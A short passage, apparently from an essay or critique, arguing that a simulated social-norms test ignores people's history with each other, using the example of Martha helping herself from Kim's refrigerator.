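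The scenes also leave out the people's history with each other. In the simulated visit to a friend's house, a guest who takes a drink without asking always breaks the norm. Martha, who helps herself from Kim's refrigerator, would fail that test even though Kim wouldn't mind.
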